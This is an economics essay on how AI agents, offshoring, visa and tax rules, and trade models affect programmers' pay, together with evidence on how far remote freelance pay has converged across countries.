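In general, p must exceed the cost of an attempt divided by the delivered cost of the person who would otherwise do the work.

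| Case | Cost of an attempt | Cost of the human alternative | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $25 | $45 | 56% |
| The agent is free | $20 | $45 | 44% |
| Checking takes 7.5 minutes | $15 | $45 | 33% |
| Checking takes 30 minutes | $45 | $45 | 100% |
| The alternative is the onshore programmer | $25 | $62 | 40% |

The time spent checking an agent's work affects the savings far more than the agent's price does. If checking takes the programmer half an hour, even an agent that never fails saves nothing. If an automated test reduces that to one minute, a 14% success rate is enough to make the agent worth using. Such quick checks are the best reason to expect agents to take over well-specified work early.

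The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the view. An agent needs a success rate of only 40% to be worth trying before an onshore programmer, because the buyer has more to save. Price alone would therefore lead firms to replace their expensive workers first. For offshored work to go first, it must be so much easier to specify and check that agents reach the higher success rate required there but fall short of 40% on onshore work. That is plausible if the offshore team runs tests while the onshore team designs systems, but much less so if both teams do the same job, as they increasingly do in captive centres that build a company's core products.

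The threshold also depends on what happens after a failure. A checker will sometimes approve bad work. If one failed attempt in ten is approved and costs $200 to fix, the agent has to succeed 67% of the time. But a failed attempt may leave a usable draft, and if that cuts the offshore programmer's cost to $35, the threshold drops to 43%. Buyers can also run the agent again, although a task it has already failed is probably harder than average.

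### Effects on pay and on where people work

An agent that passes the threshold limits what anyone can charge for the same task. At a success rate of 80%, the buyer hires a person before trying the agent only if that person's delivered cost is below $25 / 0.8, or about $31. If fees and coordination costs stay the same, the offshore programmer's pay would have to fall from $25 an hour to about $15.50. The onshore programmer would have to cost no more than about $41 an hour, down from $80. The limit applies wherever the worker lives, but it affects offshore workers earlier if buyers try agents on offshored tasks first.

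Freelancers who bid for every job can cut their prices immediately, while firms with salaried engineers are more likely to stop hiring. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models both responses for a country whose firms replace local workers with foreign AI agents. In the model, pay falls to the lowest level workers will accept, after which further use of agents reduces paid hours. For a programmer doing offshored work in Pune, that minimum depends on what else they could do for a living.

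Some early evidence points to weaker hiring. According to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*, the World Bank found that after ChatGPT's release, job listings in South Asia fell about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgement. The Bank later found slower hiring at multinationals' local affiliates and at firms that supply global companies. Neither result shows that the work went to AI agents, since foreign clients were also hiring less at home.

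The agent's price is not fixed either. In Levy Yeyati's model it lies between the supplier's own cost and the cost of the human alternative:

P = ζH + (1 − ζ)m

P is the price, H is the most the buyer would pay before preferring a human, m is the supplier's cost, and ζ is the supplier's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. If 80% of attempts succeed and checking costs $20, the buyer in the example would pay up to $16 for an attempt. If an attempt costs the supplier $1 and bargaining power is equal, the price is $8.50. Closing the offshore team would send failed tasks to the $62 onshore programmer. The buyer would then pay up to about $30, and the price would rise to about $15. Levy Yeyati similarly argues that countries that lose the skills to do the work themselves face higher prices when they renew contracts. A buyer may therefore gain from keeping a few offshore engineers, even when they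 are idle.

Some work also moves to the buyer's country as supervision of AI. For example, 1,000 hours' worth of finished work takes offshore programmers about 1,110 hours without the agent. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, they spend about 220 hours on its failures, and onshore programmers spend 250 hours checking its work. The onshore gain is less than a third of the offshore loss, and smaller still once the buyer needs less coordination. Huxiu reports that AI has already led clients of Indian IT firms to bring some work back in-house. If AI returns offshored jobs to Ohio, there will probably be far fewer than left, and the people checking the AI's work will need enough experience to spot a bad result.

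### Offshore workers can run agents too

An offshore programmer could check the agent's work instead of someone in Chicago. Including fees and coordination, the offshore programmer costs $40.50 an hour. If they check as fast as the onshore programmer, checking costs about $10 and each attempt costs about $15 in total. The agent then needs to succeed only a third of the time to break even. At 80% success, the average cost falls from $34 to $24. On these numbers, the cheapest arrangement is an offshore worker with an agent.

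The advantage disappears if the offshore checker needs twice as long, or if someone onshore spends more than about seven minutes repeating the check. The reply therefore works when offshore workers know the client's business well enough to judge the result, and the client gives them access to its systems and trusts their approval. It fails when the law or the client's rules require someone at headquarters to sign off. It also fails when software can do all the checking, because the agent costs the same everywhere and there is no human labour left to save money on.

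Indian IT firms hope to win AI work from American companies, according to Punit's *Indian IT industry wants to take on 'unglamorous' AI work* (2026). The brokerage Systematix expects demand from businesses that need help integrating AI and managing data, even as automation puts pressure on suppliers that sell labour, according to webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026). Business Today (2026) reports that even Khosla thinks India could become the largest exporter of AI-based goods and services within 15 years.

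Ide and Talamas's model of global knowledge work gives this view some theoretical support. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* explains that emerging economies can use basic agents as extra workers, which frees their most knowledgeable people to solve harder problems. More sophisticated agents add problem-solvers in rich countries, which raises demand for routine work abroad. But the economists think that agents able to work for days unaided may replace the least knowledgeable workers, or that the best managers may choose to work with agents instead of them. A senior engineer in Bengaluru could therefore benefit while a new graduate there can't find a first job.

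Even where the reply succeeds and the work stays offshore, jobs may still be lost. An hour's worth of work takes the offshore programmer about 67 minutes without the agent. With it, they spend 15 minutes checking and an average of 13 minutes redoing failures, for a total of 28 minutes. Clients would have to buy about 2.4 times as much work to keep the same number of programmers busy.

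## The view that pay gaps persist and growing demand offsets the pressure

Two claims separate optimists about pay from everyone else. The first is that clients will buy far more technical work once it gets cheaper, so onshore programmers can end up better paid even after some of their tasks have moved abroad. The second is that much of the trouble of buying work abroad has little to do with skill or language, so AI won't remove it, and a programmer in Lahore will stay cheap but awkward to hire. Either claim could be true without the other. They also conflict a little, because barriers to hiring abroad keep clients from getting the cheaper work that is supposed to raise demand.

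In the invented example, the claim about barriers means that the coordination cost k stays at $15 an hour. If both workers use AI, the buyer then saves about as much by hiring abroad as before, so employers have no new reason to go abroad.

### Barriers that AI leaves in place

A client who gets useless code from a stranger overseas is unlikely to sue over a $334 job. Platforms reduce this risk with ratings, and larger buyers rely on long relationships with a few suppliers. Both take time to build, however good the AI is. AI may also make trust harder to establish, because a fluent application or a face on a video call no longer proves much. In July 2025, according to the US Justice Department, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans at more than 300 companies. Chapman kept the companies'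 laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the country. Employers who respond by insisting on meeting candidates in person make hiring abroad more expensive.

Legal responsibility is also hard to send abroad. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that buys IT services from an outside supplier remains fully responsible for its own compliance. A supplier in Pune can promise compensation for a failure, but the bank still answers to the regulator. (The same goes for an AI company that sells the bank an agent, so this barrier mostly protects the people inside the bank who check and sign things off.)

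Data protection and arms-export rules limit what offshore workers may see. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts sending personal data to countries whose safeguards the European Commission has not approved, unless the parties add protections such as standard contract terms. European regulators count even viewing the data on a screen in another country as a transfer. In engineering design, American arms-export rules treat showing a foreign national the technical drawings of a weapon as an export, which generally needs a licence. AI can help in limited ways, for instance by generating fake customer records for testing, but it does not remove the need for a licence.

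Time zones may matter more once AI speeds up the coding. Suppose a project takes ten days of programming and raises four questions that only the client can answer. A programmer in the client's office gets the answers within minutes and finishes in ten days. A programmer in Bengaluru loses a day to each question and takes 14 days, 40% longer. If AI cuts the programming to two days, the onshore programmer takes two days and the offshore one takes six, three times as long. The offshore programmer can work on something else in the meantime, so the client loses time more than money. Hiring in Bogotá instead of Bengaluru also avoids most of the delay, so time zones affect which countries get the work more than whether it goes offshore.

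Knowledge held inside the client's firm is probably the least durable of these barriers. An AI assistant can explain what a billing program does, but it may not have access to the reason for an odd rounding rule, such as a large customer's demand in 2014. Firms that want their AI tools to work well have a reason to write such details down, and offshore teams can then read them too.

Captive centres pose a problem for this half of the view. Their engineers are the company's own employees, work on its systems under its security rules and stay long enough to learn the business. This already lets companies, at least those large enough to need hundreds of engineers, avoid much of the problem of trust and internal knowledge. The barriers should remain strongest for small buyers and one-off jobs.

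### Visa and tax rules in the United States

Governments can also directly raise or lower the cost of foreign work. Three American measures have had the most attention, but only one is in force.

The H-1B visa allows an American employer to bring in a foreign professional for several years. Congress generally limits new visas to 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026) reports that 71% of the petitions approved in the 2024 financial year were for people born in India. In September 2025 President Trump restricted new visas to workers whose employers had paid an extra $100,000, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). Employers otherwise pay about $2,000 to $5,000, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*.

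Courts have blocked the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled on 8 June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Visa Application Fee Rejected by Judge* (2026). On 24 July, an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while the government appeals. The law firm Adams and Reese reports that the Department of Homeland Security has agreed not to collect the fee for now, but plans to collect it if the order is lifted. In September, Trump extended the policy for another year. On 30 September, a second judge, in California, blocked both the original policy and the extension because the agencies had skipped the required public consultation.

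The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is also trying to charge the fee by a different legal route. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, but has no effect unless DHS issues a final rule. DHS expects to raise $8.8 billion a year, according to Free Press Journal's *US Proposes Over ₹98 Lakhs Additional Fee On Cap-Subject H-1B Visa Applications*. That is $103,265 times 85,000 places, so DHS seems to assume that employers would still fill every place. Shen (2026) points out in *Comment to DHS’s NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265 on All H-1B Visa*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, that by DHS's own account the earlier payment cut petitions for workers applying from abroad by more than 90%. The Chamber is a business lobby that is suing over the fee. Some of the fall may also reflect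 employers switching to foreign graduates of American universities, most of whom the original order exempted.

A $100,000 visa fee makes it more expensive to bring engineers to the United States, but companies can still send the work abroad. Spread over a three-year visa, the fee adds about $17 to the cost of each hour an engineer works in the United States. If that engineer coordinates ten programmers in India, the fee adds only $1.67 to the cost of each hour of their work. It therefore discourages immigration much more than offshoring, and may encourage offshoring, as earlier visa limits did. Pavithran reports that Alphabet and some other large users of the visa have moved to expand in India.

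The measure in force is a tax rule that since 2022 has made American companies spread the deduction for foreign research, including software development, over 15 years. They also had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years until Public Law 119-21, signed in July 2025, restored the immediate deduction for domestic work. That law kept the 15-year period for foreign work, so a company that spends $100 on developing software in India can deduct only about $3.33 in the first year. At the 21% federal tax rate, and counting money a year from now as worth 8% less, the delay costs a profitable company as much as an 11% surcharge on the payment. The rule covers work done in any foreign country, so moving the work from India to another low-wage country makes no difference. However, under the Internal Revenue Service's Notice 2023-63, routine maintenance of software already in use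 generally doesn't count as development, and much of what companies send offshore is maintenance.

The Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act would go much further. It would impose a 25% tax on payments to foreign persons for work that benefits consumers in the United States, and would stop companies from deducting those payments, or the tax, from their taxable profits. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

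The invented example, in which both workers use AI and onshore work costs about $62, shows roughly what each measure is worth. The table assumes that all $32.50 of pay and fees goes abroad.

| Measure | Status | Offshore delivered cost | Saving against onshore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $45 | 27% |
| $100,000 visa fee for one coordinator per ten programmers | Blocked by courts | $47 | 24% |
| 15-year deduction for foreign software development | In force | $49 | 21% |
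| HIRE Act, 25% tax alone | Proposed | $54 | 12% |
| HIRE Act, tax and lost deductions | Proposed | $66 | none (7% dearer) |

Only the full HIRE Act would make an onshore programmer cheaper than an offshore one. The rule now in force removes about a quarter of the saving from offshoring, and less where the work is mostly maintenance. Current American law therefore slows offshoring somewhat but is far from stopping it, so the optimists have to rely on their argument that growing demand will offset the pressure on wages.

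### How offshoring can raise the pay of the workers it competes with

The best-known version of that argument is Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's *Trading Tasks* (2008). Earlier trade models mostly had countries exchanging finished goods. *Trading Tasks* has them exchanging tasks, with the surprising result that workers can gain when their own tasks are offshored.

Producing anything takes many tasks, some of them for less skilled workers and some for more skilled ones. The paper mostly follows the less skilled, but the reasoning also works for skilled tasks, so programmers will do as the example. A task costs the firm W if an onshore programmer does it. Sending it abroad costs

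β × t(i) × W*

where W* is offshore pay, t(i) is higher for tasks that are harder to do at a distance, and β is the general difficulty of working remotely. Better communications lower β for every task at once, and AI might do the same. The firm sends away the easiest tasks first and stops at the one for which the two costs are equal.

Suppose a piece of software takes ten one-hour tasks, and onshore programmers cost $80 an hour. Done entirely at home, it costs $800. Now β falls, so that three of the tasks cost $40, $50 and $60 abroad, with fees and coordination included, while each of the other seven would still cost more than $100. The firm moves the three, and the total drops to $150 + $560 = $710. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg summarise the saving in a ratio they call Ω, the cost of the full set of tasks relative to doing them all onshore. With I as the share of tasks that have moved and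 F as their cost averaged over all ten tasks,

Ω = (1 − I) + F/W = 0.7 + 15/80 = 0.89

For the firm, this is as good as having onshore programmers who are 13% more productive.

Three effects determine what happens to pay. The *productivity effect* raises it. Software that costs $710 to make and sells for $800 earns a $90 profit, so firms expand and compete for programmers. If the price stays at $800, firms can pay up to ($800 − $150) / 7, or about $93 an hour, which is a 16% raise for programmers even though they have lost three tasks in ten.

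The *relative-price effect* pushes down onshore programmers' pay. When firms produce more software, its price falls compared with other goods, and part of the gain goes to customers. The *labour-supply effect* also pushes down their pay. Each piece of software now needs seven onshore hours instead of ten, so keeping every programmer busy takes 43% more software. If the number of designers, managers and other colleagues stays the same, each extra piece is worth less to the firm.

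Under some conditions only the productivity effect remains, and programmers always gain. In a small country that sells at world prices, producing more does not lower the price. If the country also has at least as many industries as types of worker, the industries that use programmers most intensively can expand and absorb the freed hours without a pay cut. The United States is not a small country in software, so the other two effects can't be ignored there.

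More generally, workers whose tasks move still gain if the productivity effect is larger than the other two effects combined. In the example, the programmers' pay rises as long as the value of a piece of software stays above $710, so that it falls by less than the cost did. They earn about $86 an hour if the value is $750, and about $73 if it is $660.

Buyers must therefore buy 43% more software in response to a price cut of at most 11%. That requires a price elasticity of demand of about 3, so that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 3%. This is high for a whole industry. The elasticity needed is somewhat lower in practice, because programmers can also leave software firms for banks, carmakers and hospitals.

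The effect on onshore pay depends heavily on the size of the saving. If the three tasks had cost $78 each abroad, the firm would still have moved them, but it would have saved only $6 on the whole job. The same 30% of onshore hours would be displaced, and the elasticity of demand needed to keep pay at $80 would be about 47, which no industry has. Onshore workers are therefore most at risk from offshoring that is only just worthwhile. This is a problem for anyone who relies on both halves of the optimistic view, because barriers that remove most of the saving without stopping the move leave onshore programmers with the competition and almost none of the extra demand.

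The model also assumes that programmers are interchangeable and that wages adjust until all of them have jobs. If junior programmers did the three tasks that moved offshore and seniors did the seven that stayed, the seniors get the raise. A tester in Chicago can lose a job even when the average onshore programmer gains.

### When the partner catches up

Economists had argued over the effect on the whole country a few years earlier, during an American panic about call centres and programming jobs going to India. In *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan (2004) argued that buying services from abroad is ordinary international trade, so the country gains overall, though some people in it may lose. Their simplest model has one good made with labour and capital. When firms can buy labour services from abroad at a lower wage, domestic wages fall, but the owners of capital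 gain more than workers lose. They showed that labour can also gain in models with more goods and more kinds of worker.

Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate, had objected to this sort of confidence in the previous issue of the same journal. Samuelson (2004) accepted that a rich country gains from opening up to trade, but argued that it can later lose permanently if its partner becomes better at producing what the rich country exports.

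In a hypothetical example, Americans have 100 hours of labour and Indians have 1,000, and everyone spends half their income on software and half on back-office work. In an hour, an American can produce four units of software or two of back-office work, while an Indian can produce 0.1 units of software or 0.4 of back-office work. Without trade, an hour's work gets an American two units of software and one of back-office work. With trade, Americans produce 400 units of software, Indians produce 400 units of back-office work, and they exchange the two one for one, so an hour's work gets an American two units of each.

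Next, suppose Indians become twice as good at back-office work, which they already export. It gets cheaper, and the American hour brings two units of software and four of back-office work. But suppose they instead become eight times as good at software, so that an Indian hour produces 0.8 units. Software is now worth only half a unit of back-office work in both countries, so neither has anything to gain from trading. The American is back to two units of software and one of back-office work, although American productivity hasn't changed at all. India is still poorer, and America has lost everything it had gained from trade. (It cannot do worse than that in this model, and Samuelson did not claim that protection was the right response.)

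Both sides were right, because they were analysing different events. Bhagwati and colleagues looked at a service that people could buy across borders for the first time, and distinguished this from growth in a trading partner's skills. AI could cause either. Live translation that lets a firm in Ohio hire in Vietnam for the first time mostly opens up new trade. A model that teaches programmers in Hyderabad what the best Californian engineers know is much closer to Samuelson's case, and this is how Baldwin expects AI to spread skill. America should gain if AI mainly makes Indians better at testing and maintenance, which they already sell, but the risk to it is greater if AI makes them better at designing new products.

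### When the cheaper supplier is an AI

Much of *Trading Tasks* carries over if an AI agent replaces the offshore team. If an agent does the three tasks for the same $150, including checking, the firm's saving, the 43% more software that someone has to buy and the possible raise to $93 are unchanged. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe automation in nearly the same terms, with a displacement effect that lowers demand for labour and a productivity effect that raises it. They warn about "so-so" technologies, which replace people while barely cutting costs. The three tasks at $78 are the offshoring equivalent. They also stress that people can move into new tasks, which *Trading Tasks* leaves out and which would support the optimists' case.

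The differences come from scarcity. Offshore programmers are limited in number, so their pay rises as firms hire more of them, which weakens the incentive to move more tasks offshore. A company that wants another thousand copies of an AI agent needs chips and electricity, which can be in short supply for a while, but it doesn't have to train a thousand people. Growing use is therefore much less likely to raise the agent's price and protect the remaining jobs.

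Onshore programmers can earn the higher wage of $93 an hour only because nobody does the other seven tasks for less. Suppose the agent improves and takes over four of them at $20 each. If the software still sells for $800, firms could pay ($800 − $230) / 3, or $190 an hour, for the last three. Competition from offshore programmers who can do those tasks for a little over $100 an hour would keep onshore pay well below $190, but it would still be higher than at the start. Keeping every programmer busy at $80 or more would now take over three times as much software as at the start, compared with 43% more after the first three tasks moved. But the price could fall by as much as 41% instead of 11%, so the elasticity needed is about 2.3 instead of 3. If the agent then learns the last three tasks, also at $20 each, employers will have no reason to pay onshore or offshore programmers more than $20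 an hour for them.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds the same pattern in a model of the whole economy. Wages can rise for a long time as machines take over more tasks, then collapse as machines get close to doing them all. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages can keep rising. Rising pay for programmers during the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence about their later pay.

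A common reply is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Americans who are better than Indians at both software and back-office work still buy back-office work from India, because their own hours are worth more in software. Similarly, people would keep some work even if AI were better at all of it, as long as computing power was scarce and had more valuable uses. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that the work will pay well. If computing becomes cheap enough to deliver an hour's worth of programming for $5, a human programmer can always find work by charging $4.

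Samuelson's warning also applies differently to AI agents. A more productive Indian programmer earns income in India and competes with American exports, whereas much of the income from AI agents goes to the companies that own the models and chips, many of them American. The United States as a whole is therefore less likely to lose from AI agents than from a more skilled India. Its programmers are more exposed, however, because the supply of AI agents is not limited by the number of people who can do the job.

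## How far remote pay has converged across countries

If remote work were a single market, a client would pay the same for a given job whether the freelancer lived in Pune or Pittsburgh. People who expect AI to cause an offshoring boom think pay across countries will move closer together, while those who expect the barriers to offshoring to last think the gap will stay. Both groups need to know how wide the gap was before AI could write usable code. Online labour platforms are the best place to measure it, because everyone on them works remotely and clients can compare rates worldwide in one currency.

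### Pay on one large platform

The fullest measurement comes from Brinatti and colleagues, who collected the public profiles of 100,023 freelancers in 183 countries from a platform that handled about $2 billion of work in 2020. For some 30,000 of these freelancers, they also collected job histories, with the hourly rates clients paid and often the client's identity and location. In 87% of the jobs, the client and the freelancer were in different countries.

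Brinatti and colleagues used a regression to estimate the average difference in pay between freelancers in different countries with similar recorded characteristics. The regression held constant their occupation, past jobs and earnings on the platform, skill-test scores, success rates, availability, speed of reply and whether they worked through an agency.

Brinatti and colleagues estimate that the freelancer's country accounts for 31% of the variance in pay, the freelancer's other characteristics combined for 24%, and the client's country for almost nothing. Freelancers in higher-paid countries also tend to have characteristics that clients pay more for, so part of the variance could count towards either. The economists got 31% by splitting this overlap equally. Country's share would be 23% if all of the overlap went to the other characteristics, and 38% if all of it went to country.

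The elasticity of freelancers' pay with respect to their country's income per head is 0.22, so 1% more income per head goes with 0.22% more pay. A freelancer in a country with half of America's income per head can therefore expect to earn about 14% less than a similar American, and one in a country with a tenth of it about 40% less. India's income per head was roughly a thirtieth of America's, which implies pay at 47% of the American level. Actual Indian pay is about a third of the American level, so something besides average income must also lower it. The link between pay and income per head arises partly because different clients hire in different countries. Among freelancers who worked for the same client, the elasticity drops to 0.15, and the 40% gap becomes 29%.

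Gaps in local pay are far wider. Brinatti and colleagues compared remote pay with what local employers paid for similar office jobs, such as bookkeeping and database administration, and found an elasticity of 0.18. If local pay in a country is a tenth of the American level, remote pay is only about a third lower, so a gap of ten to one shrinks to about 1.5 to one. (The figures for local pay were several years older than the platform data, so this is a rough comparison.)

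Brinatti and colleagues found that freelancers in poorer countries tended to earn more than those in richer ones once pay was adjusted for local prices. By the OECD figures on Indian and American pay, a dollar buys about four times as much in India, so an Indian freelancer on a third of the American rate can buy roughly 40% more than the American. Freelancers in poorer countries therefore have a good reason to stay on the platform even though clients pay them much less.

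### What happens when a currency falls

Suppose a freelancer in Pune charges $10 an hour when a dollar buys 80 rupees, and so earns 800 rupees an hour. The dollar then rises by 10%, to 88 rupees. If the freelancer kept charging $10, they would earn 880 rupees an hour. If the rate depended only on what local employers pay, the freelancer would charge $9.09 and still earn 800 rupees.

Freelancers' pay in dollars mostly holds when the dollar rises. Brinatti and colleagues studied 88,399 changes in pay between successive jobs by the same freelancer from 2012 to January 2020, and estimated that dollar pay falls by about 0.2% when the dollar rises by 1%. If the dollar rose 10% against the rupee, a freelancer in Pune charging $10 an hour would cut the rate to about $9.81, which would be worth 863 rupees, 8% more than before. A local programmer on a rupee salary would get no raise. Freelancers in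 Pune would accept slightly less online because local jobs would be worth fewer dollars, but freelancers in Manila would have no such reason to cut their rates, which keeps the dollar price from falling much.

The fall in freelancers' dollar pay when their currency weakens is also some of the best evidence on why pay differs between countries. Their skills do not decline in the month the currency falls, so the drop must have another cause, and the local job market is the obvious candidate. The response to exchange rates, 0.20, is also close to the elasticity of pay with income per head, 0.22, which suggests that local conditions could explain most of the gap between countries.

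The match may be partly luck. The response rises to 0.25 if the economists leave out freelancers whose pay did not change between jobs, and falls to 0.08 if they use asking rates from January 2019 and November 2020. Lee (2024), in *Discussion of The International Price of Remote Work*, also points out that the method assumes exchange rates move independently of skill and demand. Economists generally accept that assumption only for short periods, but some freelancers may go a long time between jobs.

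Freelancers also respond to each other's pay. When average pay in a field such as programming or writing changes by 1%, a freelancer's own pay changes by about 0.74%. Rates could rise together because clients everywhere want more websites, so Brinatti and colleagues used only the changes in competitors' pay they could predict from inflation and exchange rates in the competitors' countries. As a check, they looked at pay in the field least like the freelancer's own and found no detectable effect on the freelancer's pay.

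How much foreign pay affects an American freelancer's rate depends on how much of the work in their field foreigners do. Indian freelancers did 51% of the jobs in software and web development, but only 11% in writing and translation. If Indian pay fell by 10%, the estimate implies that an American programmer's rate would fall by about 3.8%, from $40 an hour to $38.50, and an American writer's by less than 1%. The true effect on the programmer could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Still, this is direct evidence of wage pressure from abroad, at least among freelancers. If AI led Indian programmers to charge less, American rates would presumably fall in the same way.

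### Why the gap remains

Most of the evidence suggests that remote pay differs across countries because workers have different local job options. A freelancer in Nairobi who could earn $3 an hour at a local firm may accept $6 online, while one in Toronto would turn it down. Pay also follows local incomes within the United States. Brinatti and colleagues found that freelancers in richer states ask for more, with an elasticity of 0.26 with respect to state income. Distrust of foreigners, visa rules and poor English are unlikely to explain these differences between states.

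Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2018), in *The Global Platform Economy*, found the same pattern in about 10,000 writing and graphic design jobs that American and Canadian clients bought on a large platform in 2013. Freelancers in a country with twice the local pay earned about 25% more for writing and 20% more for design, which correspond to elasticities of 0.32 and 0.26. The paper describes these as an extra 32 or 26 cents for each extra dollar of local pay, but the estimates relate percentage differences, not dollar amounts. Both elasticities are higher than the 0.18 that Brinatti and colleagues found in later data. This difference doesn't show that pay converged in between, because the two studies cover different occupations, measure local pay differently and don't track the gap over time.

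*Not a Lot of People Know Where It Is* (2016), an earlier draft on the writing jobs, shows that visible quality explains little of the gap. Freelancers in rich countries earned an average of $17.60 an hour and those in poorer countries $6.25, although the two groups had nearly the same ratings and experience. Accounting for local wages shrank the unexplained gap to about a quarter of its previous size. One freelancer said in an interview that transcribing an hour of audio took a full day and paid $30, about the same as a day's pay at a call centre.

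That result probably overstates the role of local jobs. The draft had wage data for only eight countries, and low-wage countries also tend to have less familiar universities and worse reputations with clients, so some of the effect attributed to local wages could come from clients' distrust. Lehdonvirta, Hjorth and colleagues (2021), in *Global earnings disparities in remote platform work*, attribute about 35% of the variation in pay to freelancers' home countries, close to the 31% from Brinatti and colleagues. They think freelancers from poorer countries earn less because they have fewer local opportunities, not because they are less competent. They also find that clients' perceptions of a country could explain a significant part of the variation.

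A client might distrust a Kenyan freelancer out of dislike for hiring Kenyans, or because the client knows nothing about that freelancer and relies on an impression of the average Kenyan. The 2016 draft tested for dislike by checking whether clients who seldom hired from poorer countries paid freelancers from those countries especially badly when they did, and found no sign of it. If clients are instead relying on averages, a good record should help freelancers from poorer countries more, because it replaces the client's guess with facts. It did in the draft and, for writing jobs, in the 2018 paper. Another possible explanation for this pattern is that newcomers from poorer countries bid very low to win their first reviews and then raise their rates.

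A good record closes the pay gap between countries very slowly. Lehdonvirta and colleagues calculate that a freelancer from the lowest-income country would need about a thousand completed projects to earn as much as one from the highest-income country. The average writer in their data had completed 62, so hardly anyone reaches that number. One Kenyan interviewed for *Not a Lot of People Know Where It Is* invented an Australian identity instead, and studied the supposed home suburb online to make it convincing. The interviewee then got steady writing work, but at only about $5 an hour.

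Lee points out that freelancers in rich countries may also be more skilled in ways that test scores don't measure, which could explain some of the gap. Lee suggests checking whether people who move to a richer country start to earn more. If their pay rose soon after they moved, skill would be an unlikely explanation. Until someone runs that test, the exchange-rate result is the best reason to think that skill explains only part of the gap.

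### Cities and scarce skills

*The global polarisation of remote work* (Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, 2022) mapped 1.8 million jobs from one platform between 2013 and 2020. Freelancers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia charged more than $30 an hour on average, compared with about $6 in Bangladesh and the Philippines. Income per head is only a rough guide to these rates, since Russian freelancers charged about as much as Americans although Russia is much poorer. Pay also varies widely within countries, which these national averages don't show.

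In the poorer countries, the region around the capital attracted more than 15 times as many jobs per person as other regions, and its freelancers earned 53% more an hour. In a group made up mostly of richer countries, freelancers in capital regions earned 24% more. The advantage seems to come from features of capitals such as educated people and good internet connections. Once Braesemann and colleagues controlled for these and other regional differences, freelancers in capital regions earned slightly less than those elsewhere. A client looking for cheap programmers therefore can't simply go wherever wages are lowest, because people with the right skills cluster in cities, where they also have better alternatives.

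Skill also affects pay within each country. Jobs that rely on computing skills paid an average of $16 to $17 an hour, while the two groups of mostly clerical and spoken work paid $6 to $9. Some of the best-paid work required something hard to learn abroad, such as knowledge of American law or an American accent for recording adverts. Braesemann and colleagues conclude that pay varies more between occupations than between countries. Brinatti and colleagues seem to contradict this, finding that country mattered more than occupation and every other characteristic combined. The results probably differ because the first study compares averages for whole occupations and countries, while the second breaks down the pay differences between individual freelancers. In both studies, remote work is many separate markets, and pay has converged further in some than in others.

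Remote pay seems to have converged most in the kinds of work for which clients hire abroad most. Brinatti and colleagues found that foreign freelancers received 86% of American clients' spending on mobile app development, 65% on mechanical engineering and 24% on corporate law. Hiring abroad may narrow the pay gaps, or clients may be more willing to hire abroad where they see little difference between workers.

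### Pay since ChatGPT, and rates for training AI

All of these data end by November 2020. The closest later evidence is from Cao and Li, who found a 5.5% relative gain in total earnings for non-native English speakers on Upwork. Total earnings depend on hours as well as rates. Even if the whole gain came from higher hourly pay and applied fully to Indian freelancers, it would only raise their pay from about 33% of American pay to 35%.

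AI training is a newer test of whether remote pay has converged. AI trainers write, correct and grade the answers that language models learn from, and their work ranges from simple labelling to checking proofs. Trainers work around the world, but 58% are in the United States, 7.2% in India and 4.6% in the Philippines, according to the payroll company Deel. If a mathematician's correction is equally useful wherever it comes from, AI developers have little obvious reason to pay mathematicians in Nairobi less than those elsewhere.

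AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that companies hiring AI trainers often pay according to what is customary in each country, with huge differences between poorer countries and Europe or the United States. This has created a black market in which people in low-income countries buy accounts registered to residents of richer ones. Changing accounts doesn't make the buyer better at the job, so the trade suggests that companies pay more in richer countries for work they would also accept from poorer ones.

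It is unclear how large the difference is. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026), from a company that recruits AI trainers, gives a median of $25 to $33 an hour and $75 to $200 or more for specialists. Its figures come from job adverts and listings, and it does not compare countries. Adverts can also be a poor guide to earnings. One computer science graduate in India earned about $280 a month from Mercor after it had advertised about $100 an hour, according to ovr.news' *Indian Workers Fuel AI Training* (2026), a summary of a report in the Belgian newspaper *La Libre*. Without the number of hours worked, nobody can tell whether the rate was low or there was little work.

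Unpaid time makes comparison harder still. Scale AI, which owns the training platform Outlier, told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. But workers interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* estimated that, counting unpaid meetings and training, they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These estimates put American pay barely above Portuguese pay, but they come from only a few workers. None of these figures reliably measures how pay for the same AI-training task varies by country. The evidence that rates differ is reasonably good, but it can't show whether the gap is wider or narrower than it was on freelance platforms before ChatGPT.

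### Who keeps the difference

The remaining pay gap is large enough that clients can save a lot by hiring abroad, while freelancers there can earn more than they would locally. In a hypothetical example, an American freelancer bills $60 an hour and a similar Indian freelancer bills $20. With a 5% platform fee, the client pays $63 for the American's work or $21 for the Indian's. The platform also takes 10% of the Indian freelancer's billing, leaving $18 an hour, compared with $8 at a local job.

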